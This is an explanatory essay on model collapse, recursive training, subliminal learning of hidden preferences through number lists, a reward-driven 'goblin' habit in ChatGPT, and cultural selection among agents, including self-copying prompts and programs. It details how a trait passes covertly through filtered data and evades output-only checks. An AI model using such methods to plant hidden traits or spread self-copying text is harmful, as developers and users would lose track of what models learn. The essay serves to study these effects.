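The fan can't vanish from the training data if the company keeps its original reports there. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier studies had mostly replaced the old data at each step, whereas developers have tended to train on larger and larger datasets. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

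Researchers trained sequences of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model's stories either replaced the previous training set or were added to all the data collected so far. Replacement made the models worse at predicting held-out stories at every size tested, from 9 million to 125 million weights, while with accumulation the error stayed level or fell. By the eighth round of replacement, one model was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant", while models trained on accumulated data still wrote coherent stories.

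A larger training set explains only part of the difference between accumulating data and replacing it. When the researchers replaced the data but made each new set as large as the accumulated one, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with linear models, where they can calculate the error exactly. Let the error from fitting the first model be 1. With replacement, every later round adds another 1. With accumulation, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error:

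1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … < 1.65

After ten rounds, the error is 10 with replacement and 1.55 with accumulation. In the control with larger but entirely new training sets, round i adds 1/i to the error, which reaches 2.9 after ten rounds and grows without limit, though very slowly.

A bound on the average error doesn't guarantee that rare details survive. In a similar experiment with images of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. The incident reports show how this could happen. If the company keeps every report but its models write at a temperature of 0.8, the three original fan reports remain, but the fan's share falls from 0.3% to roughly 0.05% by the time the archive holds ten batches of 1,000.

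The web resembles accumulation more than replacement, since many old pages stay online. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well human writing survives. They also follow a single line of models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that many studies have found that error stays bounded when developers keep the original data, but that few have examined the long-term effects of several models training on one another's output.

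### Grammar over ten generations

Prediction error shows that a model has changed but not how its language has changed. Guo and colleagues tracked specific grammatical features as they trained models on their own output for ten generations. They used Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, and started with 50,000 passages from a public text collection. At each generation, the previous model wrote 50,000 new passages and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on them, so changes could pass from one generation to the next only through the text.

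Guo and colleagues' main measure is how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" describe similar events with the same structure, so pairs like this raise the score. With Llama 2, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. They argue that ordinary model collapse would produce only the fall. They say repeated learning first makes language more regular, but the language then loses useful distinctions because nothing requires the text to communicate anything.

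To test this, they compared unfiltered text with text from two filters that each removed 30% of the passages. One filter removed passages at random. The other kept the passages that a larger model scored highest for usefulness to a reader, for instance because the reader could extract answers from them. The table gives the results for Llama 2.

| Measure | Start | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, random filter | Generation 10, usefulness filter |
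|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent structure | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Only the usefulness filter sustained the structure, much as removing ambiguous labels kept the alien language expressive in the experiments by Kirby and colleagues. Even with this filter, the structure score ended above the 0.43 that Guo and colleagues measured in human writing, and verbs still became more regular. Such a filter may push writing toward text that is easy for the scoring model to use. The researchers checked this by scoring with a model from a different family and got nearly the same result (0.47).

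Without a filter, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was John who left" disappeared well before simple statements.

The study is a preprint with five runs per condition, and parts of it need replication. To show that the early rise in the score wasn't just a clean-up of messy data, the researchers repeated the unfiltered chain from artificially regular text. In that control the score rose only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is less than the variation of about 0.04 between runs in the main experiment's final scores. The researchers also report that by the tenth generation the models were writing "goed" and "swimmed". It is hard to see how "goed" would have entered the chain, because every generation started from a base model that knew the correct forms, and the sampling method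 excluded very improbable words.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In the experiments so far, what the next model would learn was visible in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a preference from text that doesn't mention it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a "teacher" model in a prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without the prompt about cats. The student sometimes gives an answer like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

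This probably happens because the same weights produce every kind of output. Making a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it chooses, in ways that mean nothing to a reader. If the student starts with the same weights as the teacher did, the adjustments that best reproduce those numbers will tend to make it favour cats too. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this. If the two models start with the same weights, a small enough step toward imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from the teacher on the task that gave the teacher its trait.

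In their own tests, Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the training method. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank controls how much the additional weights can change the model. When they tested a preference for wolves with Qwen2.5-7B, 50% of the students' answers mentioned wolves at rank 32, compared with 9% before training. The figure was 1% at rank 2 and about 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) also had to be the same in training and testing. Otherwise, the 50% fell to 13%.

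Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-weight Pythia model. This and the earlier result could both be correct, because their model was much smaller and they used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

They also tested whether the teacher and student must share a starting point for the preference to transfer. For each kind of pair, they trained thousands of students under many settings and measured the share that favoured the target animal more than every comparison student did. If the preference had not transferred, that share would rarely have exceeded about 6%.

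| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia of a different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

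The gain is the percentage-point increase in the probability of naming the animal. The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the comparison students, so the typical gain across different models was smaller than these medians. A shared starting point is not strictly necessary, but little of the preference transfers without it.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students become more likely to name traits related to the teacher's preferred trait, as well as that trait itself. For example, a teacher that favours emerald might produce a student that favours a similar colour.

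Something similar can happen in a context loop. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) report in *Thought Virus* that a preference passed along a chain of six agents without any message naming it, though it weakened at each step.

### Ten generations of owls

Most of these experiments stop after one student, but Vo and colleagues continued for ten generations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had each produce 30,000 number sequences, and removed every answer that contained a letter. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining sequences and used it to generate the numbers for the next generation.

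When asked to choose an animal, the teachers always mentioned owls. Across three chains, their students mentioned owls 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. After the large first drop, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average. Every student started from a base model that never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so the decline fits the theory that chains drift toward the biases learners start with. Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would disappear.

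These percentages probably overstate the effect. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of those teachers' answers passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in random seed, the share of answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some teachers often answered in words. A fourth chain, which began with one of those teachers, did not pass the preference on.

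Whether a student's answers showed the preference also depended on the prompt. When the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. But their internal activity still differed from the base model's in roughly the same direction as the owl-trained teachers' had. When the researchers added each student's average difference from the base model to the activity of an untrained copy, that copy mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt. A developer who tested only the students' answers could easily have concluded that the preference was gone.

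The chains also show no sign of a trait growing stronger as it passes from model to model. Vo and colleagues cite a study in which Roe and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned models on ordinary text showing one of seven traits. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the writing got worse.

### What blocks a hidden preference

Removing words related to the trait can't stop subliminal learning from number lists, since the lists contain no words, but other changes to the data might. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers within each answer, or paraphrasing answers written in ordinary language, destroys the signal.

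Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's answers with random draws at those frequencies. The new lists had none of the teacher's ordering, but they still transferred 40–92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own lists with Pythia, and 5–36% with OLMo. So shuffling may remove most of the signal for some models but not for others.

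Other defences require developers to know which trait they want to block. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes adding the prompt that produced the trait to the student's training examples. Training then puts less pressure on the student to learn the trait itself, but developers can't write that prompt if they don't know about the trait. Using a teacher from a different model family than the student's seems to be a more general precaution, because it weakens the transfer whatever the trait is.

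Even that precaution may not be enough when the student learns from more than text. In an increasingly common method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed on preferences more consistently and with less training. When they excluded animal names from those probabilities, much less of the preference passed between copies of the same model, but some still did.

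### How a reward produced goblins

Unlike an owl preference planted by researchers, most verbal habits arise unintentionally. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that grew over several versions of ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the rate of mentions was nearly 80 times higher than in all other responses. Its prompt called for playful language but didn't mention goblins. Reinforcement learning encouraged the mentions further. In this stage of training, a model writes many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model is adjusted to make the higher-rated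 kinds more likely. For the same tasks, OpenAI compared answers that contained the creature words with answers that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers that contained the words.

A small advantage of this kind can compound. Suppose 1% of answers mention goblins, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a mention by 1.5. After ten rounds, 37% of answers will do so, though nobody intended it. Training on human ratings could make marker words more common in the same way, since Juzek and Ward found a general preference for them.

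The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The company suggests two possible reasons. Training on one kind of answer can change how a model writes in general. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, so the next model can learn a habit that the reward strengthened in an earlier one. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

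GPT-5.5 provides the best evidence that the goblin habit outlasted the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5, so users choosing that personality can't explain why the new model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the same reward may have been used to train it directly. The published figures can't show how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from reused answers. OpenAI could find out by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same examples, but with the creature words removed for one copy.

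OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Such a filter needs some judgement, because most mentions of frogs were about real frogs. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. The instruction changes what the model writes but leaves the learned habit in place, and users can switch it off.

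OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained entirely after the filtering, so it isn't yet clear whether removing the words is enough. Without the reward to strengthen it, the habit would probably fade. The owl experiments are a reason to check, though, because a student model learned to mention owls from data that had been filtered to contain only numbers. If the remaining training answers come from a model that tends to mention goblins and is closely related to the new one, some of the preference could pass through text that never mentions them.

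## Is this selection for self-copying content?

Goblins became more common in the output of successive OpenAI models, and the word "underscores" became more common in scientific papers. Neither increase shows that any text had features that made it more likely to be copied. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that language-model agents already meet all three. Agents run on different models with different prompts, they pass text to one another, and users and companies favour the agents that do their tasks best. Meeting these conditions makes selection possible, but it doesn't establish how much of a particular change selection caused.

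### Splitting a change into two parts

George Price, a chemist who later turned to evolutionary theory, found an equation that separates selection from everything else. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Suppose four messages are going round a company, and two contain the phrase "it is worth noting". Let z be 1 for a message with the phrase and 0 for one without it, so that the average z is the phrase's share, 0.5. For each message, w is its number of copies divided by the average number of copies, and Δz is the average z of its copies minus its own z. The covariance of w and z measures selection. It equals the average of w × z minus the average of z, and is positive if messages with the phrase have more copies on average than those without it. The other term measures transformation, the change during copying.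 It is the average of Δz weighted by w, so messages with more copies count for more.

Agents now copy each message once, and one agent adds the phrase to a message that lacked it. Three of the four copies contain the phrase, so its share rises from 50% to 75%. Every w is 1, so the selection term is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. One Δz is 1 and the other three are 0, so the transformation term is 0.25.

Suppose instead that the agents copy exactly, but make three copies of each message with the phrase and one of each message without it. Six of the eight copies contain the phrase, which is again 75%. The average number of copies is two, so w is 1.5 for messages with the phrase and 0.5 for the others. The selection term is (1.5 + 1.5)/4 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the transformation term is 0.

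The phrase can reach 75% of messages even when selection lowers its share. If agents make three copies of each plain message and one of each message with the phrase, the selection term is −0.25. But if they also add the phrase to four of the six copies of plain messages, the transformation term is 0.5, so the share rises by 0.25.

In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated the same three situations with 1,000 singers over 20 generations. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot some details. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical.

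Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing. Researchers who use it will also count luck as selection unless they use each text's expected number of copies instead of the actual number. Suppose the phrase made no difference and two of the four messages, picked at random, got three copies each. One time in six, those would be the two messages with the phrase. *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems* (Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues, 2014) dealt with luck by comparing data from four groups of eight people with a model of pure drift. Models with selection explained most of the data. A drift baseline isn't enough for language models, because they also rewrite text in consistent directions.

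Applying the equation also requires knowing which text each copy came from. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023), which attempts to relax this requirement, points out that in culture, someone can be both the "parent" and the "offspring" of the same person. Two agents that keep summarising each other's messages are in this position. Timestamps can put the messages in order, but a summary of ten messages still has ten possible parents. With models, unlike people, researchers can remove one message from the prompt, run the model again many times and see how the summary changes.

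### Memes or attractors

The psychologist Susan Blackmore and the philosopher Daniel Dennett developed Dawkins's idea of the meme into memetics. On this view, ideas and phrases are replicators, and some become common because they are good at getting copied, whether or not they benefit the people who hold them.

Dan Sperber, Nicolas Claidière and other supporters of cultural attraction theory reply that people mostly reconstruct what they learn. Claidière and colleagues give the example of a child learning the word "dog". The child can imitate the sound but has to work out the meaning, because nobody can observe a meaning. Other people's behaviour can also trigger something already latent, as with contagious laughter. Morin (2016) adds in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that people pass on culture chiefly through abilities such as argument and selective trust, which may not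 have evolved to reproduce ideas faithfully.

Claidière and colleagues illustrate attraction with two pronunciations of "data", one closer to Latin and one that fits English better. Each use of either form leads, on average, to five more uses of the same form. Each use of the Latin-like form also leads to four uses of the English-like one, while each use of the English-like form leads to only 0.1 uses of the Latin-like one. The English-like form therefore ends up with 86% of uses, even though both forms produce their own kind equally well.

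Claidière and colleagues would attribute this to attraction, because they reserve "selection" for cases where a form succeeds mainly by producing more of its own kind. Price's equation instead splits the change into selection and transformation. If each new use counts as the offspring of the use that led to it, the Latin-like form leaves 9 offspring and the English-like form 5.1, so selection favours the Latin-like form but transformation outweighs it. Two researchers could therefore agree on the numbers but disagree about whether selection occurred, because they define it differently.

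Part of the dispute is about how much "attraction" covers. Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction, and Acerbi and Mesoudi note that attraction in this sense includes all cultural change. Under that definition, no experiment could find selection instead of attraction. Only the narrower claim that copyists change texts in similar directions competes with memetics. *Culture without copying or selection* calls this convergent transformation and compares it to a bias in mutation. The changes need not be improvements. According to *What are cultural attractors?*, most researchers now accept that transmission both preserves and transforms content, although preservation and transformation remain distinct.

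If texts spread between language models as memes, groups of agents that start with different texts should stay different, and later copies should keep arbitrary details of their ancestors. If attraction dominates, groups that have never been in contact should end up with similar text, and replacing the model should change the result. The spiritual conversations between copies of Claude fit attraction, since separate pairs reached the same themes and newer models no longer do. The decline of "delve" also fits attraction. Seeds containing instructions to copy them exactly are much closer to memes. Agents may also be better hosts for memes than people, because an agent can use a tool to copy a file without changing a character.

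### A market for system prompts

The experiment that most cleanly separates selection from biased rewriting is a simulated market. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents one arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts.

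Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, accuracy didn't matter, but each token of output cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new version to a replacement agent. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had access to the payment rules.

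In a neutral condition, the researchers removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten versions of randomly chosen prompts. Any consistent change in this condition must come from the rewriting. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
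| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Without the neutral condition, the accuracy market's whole rise from 37% to 94% would have looked like the effect of selection. Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. That 29-point rise was statistically significant only before the researchers corrected for running 12 tests, so its size is uncertain. A likely reason is that the rewriting model tended to make prompts more elaborate, and longer answers were more often correct. In the last round, accuracy was 27 points higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition. This difference probably understates the effect of selection, because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average, so its prompts had been rewritten less.

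In the token market, selection overcame whatever bias the rewriting had. An agent using 309 tokens loses 209 units per round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round, while one using 160 loses 60 and lasts until the seventeenth. By the end, prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final prompts descended from one founder. This never happened in the neutral condition, even though that condition replaced agents at almost the same rate.

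The fall in accuracy also shows that a trait can covary with the number of copies without being the cause. The token market didn't reward mistakes, and inaccurate agents left more copies only because they wrote less.

The winning prompts count as replicators because their wording affected how often the software copied them. They weren't self-copying content, since no prompt caused the model reading it to reproduce it. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and describe the set-up as a demonstration that such evolution can happen.

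### A donor game without a neutral condition

Vallinder and Hughes had tried selection two years earlier with a game about generosity. Twelve agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair chose how much of its resources to give to the other, which received double that amount. Donors could see how their partner had recently treated someone else. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and scores and modified those strategies to make their own. The researchers repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models.

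On average across runs, only groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably richer over the generations, and only three of the five Claude groups succeeded. First-generation agents in those three groups gave away 50–54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. This would be expected if the starting texts had lasting effects, but with only five runs it could be a coincidence.

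Selection may explain part of the result. In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents that were eliminated, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out such a bias in rewriting. A second set of runs with randomly chosen survivors would have helped separate the two effects. The agents also knew the rules, including that the best half would survive, so a new agent could have worked out a better strategy instead of inheriting one.

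### Names that outlast their storage

In the market and the donor game, software decided which texts would have successors. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026), the agents decided more of this themselves. Three agents shared a store of text for 100 cycles and remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. Their only instructions were to explore, play and continue their work. Letters in each entry became corrupted as it aged, and the software deleted the entry after about 16 cycles. To keep anything for longer, an agent had to read it and write it again.

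In all ten runs, the text was more consistent over long periods than shuffled versions of the same text. Some invented names lasted almost the whole run and appeared in nearly every cycle. Jones and Hauert interpret this as culture in Sperber's sense, because agents reconstructed the material. They set aside names that appeared in more than one run, since those might come from the models' tendencies. This precaution may not be enough, because the names unique to one run included Lyra and Kael, which language models often give to fictional characters.

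The experiment shows inheritance much more clearly than selection. Selection was possible, because the agents together opened only about eight of the hundred or more entries each cycle. But Jones and Hauert didn't measure whether some kinds of content were more likely to be opened. An entry's label could have mattered more than its text, since agents often used names such as "cycle_47_summary" and every prompt gave the cycle number. Randomly swapping the labels would test this. Jones and Hauert also had no comparison without decay, so the persistence may not depend on decay.

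### A text that trains its own copier

Arend Hintze, who also ran the picture and caption loops, built a short program whose text spreads through a training loop (*Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze, 2026). When software runs it, the program trains a tiny new language model on the program's own text. The software then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes the program out again, sometimes with errors.

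The basic version is 1,791 bytes long. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 copies were exact. The rest had fatal errors, such as saving the new model under a garbled file name. To test whether harmless errors could be inherited, Hintze added comments that the program copies but never runs. In one copy, "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring had the same error.

Hintze reports that selection improved these programs, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions and also cause their own copying. Selection also favoured more accurate copying, but a model that copied perfectly would stop evolving because no new variants would appear. The experiment is very different from the copying of ordinary text on the web. Its models had at most about 1.2 million weights, and Hintze thinks large models cannot yet feasibly reproduce by teaching their offspring, for both technical and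 economic reasons.

### Equations for phrases shared by people and models

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, propose equations for phrases that circulate among both people and language models. If xᵢ is the share of phrase i, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ Σⱼ Mⱼᵢ

The first part is selection, in which a phrase becomes more common if its fitness fᵢ, meaning how easily it spreads, is above the average f̄. The rest is transformation, where Mᵢⱼ is the rate at which phrase j turns into phrase i. This rate depends on how similar the two phrases are and how much people and models have been exposed to phrase j. The effect of past exposure fades more slowly for models, which learn from archives, than for people.

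The theory is untested, since Solé and colleagues don't fit the equations to data or estimate any of the quantities. The equations also seem to leave out the bias seen in the retelling experiments. If similarity is the same in both directions, as it is for common measures such as edit distance, more copies of a common phrase turn into a similar rare one than the reverse, which evens out their shares. The equations would need different rates in the two directions to represent models that keep replacing "shows" with "underscores".

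### Three questions for each case

To tell whether a text is under selection for copying itself, one can ask whether the number of copies depends on its features, whether the copies inherit those features, and whether the text itself causes the copying.

| Case | Do copies vary with features? | Are the features inherited? | Does the text cause the copying? | Most likely process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
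| Whole texts in retelling chains | No, one copy each | Partly | No | Biased transformation |
| Details competing for space in a summary | Yes | Often | Indirectly, through what the model keeps | Selection among details |
| Marker words in papers | No evidence | Models mostly add them anew | No evidence | Biased transformation |
| Model-written text in search results | Yes, for style | Models mostly add the style anew | Indirectly, through ranking | Selection for a style |
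| Rare items in training loops | By chance | Yes, until they vanish | No | Drift, often with bias |
| Owl preference passed through numbers | Not tested | Yes, but it fades | No | Inheritance with a drift back |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Yes, through a reward | Probably | Indirectly, through scores | Selection by a reward |
| Polite loops in small models | No competitors | Yes | Yes | Self-copying without selection |
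| Planted seeds in agent chains | Probably | Yes, the request more than the belief | Yes | Selection for self-copying text |
| Personas on Reddit | Unknown | Themes and style | Partly, through users | Undetermined |
| Chain letter on Moltbook | Unknown | In a few reposts | Unclear | Undetermined |
| Prompts in the market | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through profits | Selection |
| Strategies in the donor game | Yes | Partly | Indirectly, through resources | Selection, perhaps with bias |
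| Names in the decaying store | Not measured | Yes | Not measured | Undetermined |
| Hintze's programs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selection for self-copying text |

Only the planted seeds and Hintze's programs have a "yes" or "probably" in all three columns, and researchers built both. The evidence that the seeds' requests caused the copying is fairly good, because seeds without a clear request tended to die out. The evidence that some versions spread better than others is weaker, since nobody has repeated the comparison.

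Search results are harder to classify. Retrievers can favour model-written passages, but a model would probably write the next answer in the same style even if it had read only human text. To measure inheritance, researchers could give the same model either human-written or model-written passages with the same facts and compare the style of its answers.

### Who does the selecting

In many of these cases, people set the rules. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose which seeds to breed, Pilgrim and colleagues decided what would bankrupt an agent, and OpenAI designed the reward that favoured goblins. Someone could object that the texts didn't evolve, because people selected them. There is a similar dispute about AI systems in general. In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution, and Maarten Boudry replied in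 *Domesticated, not feral*.

The objection doesn't show that selection was absent. Farmers who breed cattle are selecting too, and the selection term in the Price equation is the same whether a farmer's choice or a drought determines which animals leave offspring. People can also set a rule without choosing its results. When Pilgrim and colleagues put a price on tokens, accuracy fell sharply, although nothing in the market penalised correct answers.

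But the objection is a good reason not to generalise from these experiments to the web. An experiment in which researchers pick the winners shows that texts can respond to selection, but it gives much less evidence about which texts would win without the researchers. Hintze usefully distinguishes an environment from a breeder. Planners act as breeders when they improve bus timetables by copying and altering the best ones, since a timetable does nothing to copy itself. In Hintze's experiment, the software applies the same rules to every program and does not inspect the text or determine what the next version will be.

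By this standard, the seed experiments contain both kinds of selection. The researchers acted as breeders when they chose which variations to keep. In the later meetings, agents decided whether to save a seed and pass it on, but another model still judged which agents could continue to the next hop. Letting every agent continue would remove that filter.

Users who paste a persona's prompt into a new chat are more like an environment than a breeder, at least if they aren't trying to improve the prompt. A request that makes them paste the prompt more often can be under selection, just as a chain letter can. The request would be self-copying content in the strict sense only if it also caused the model to reproduce it.

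To test how much the token market's result depends on the rule that people set, researchers could stop the bankruptcies after the last round and continue with random replacements. If the prompts gradually became longer again, the short ones had lasted only because the market kept removing longer ones.
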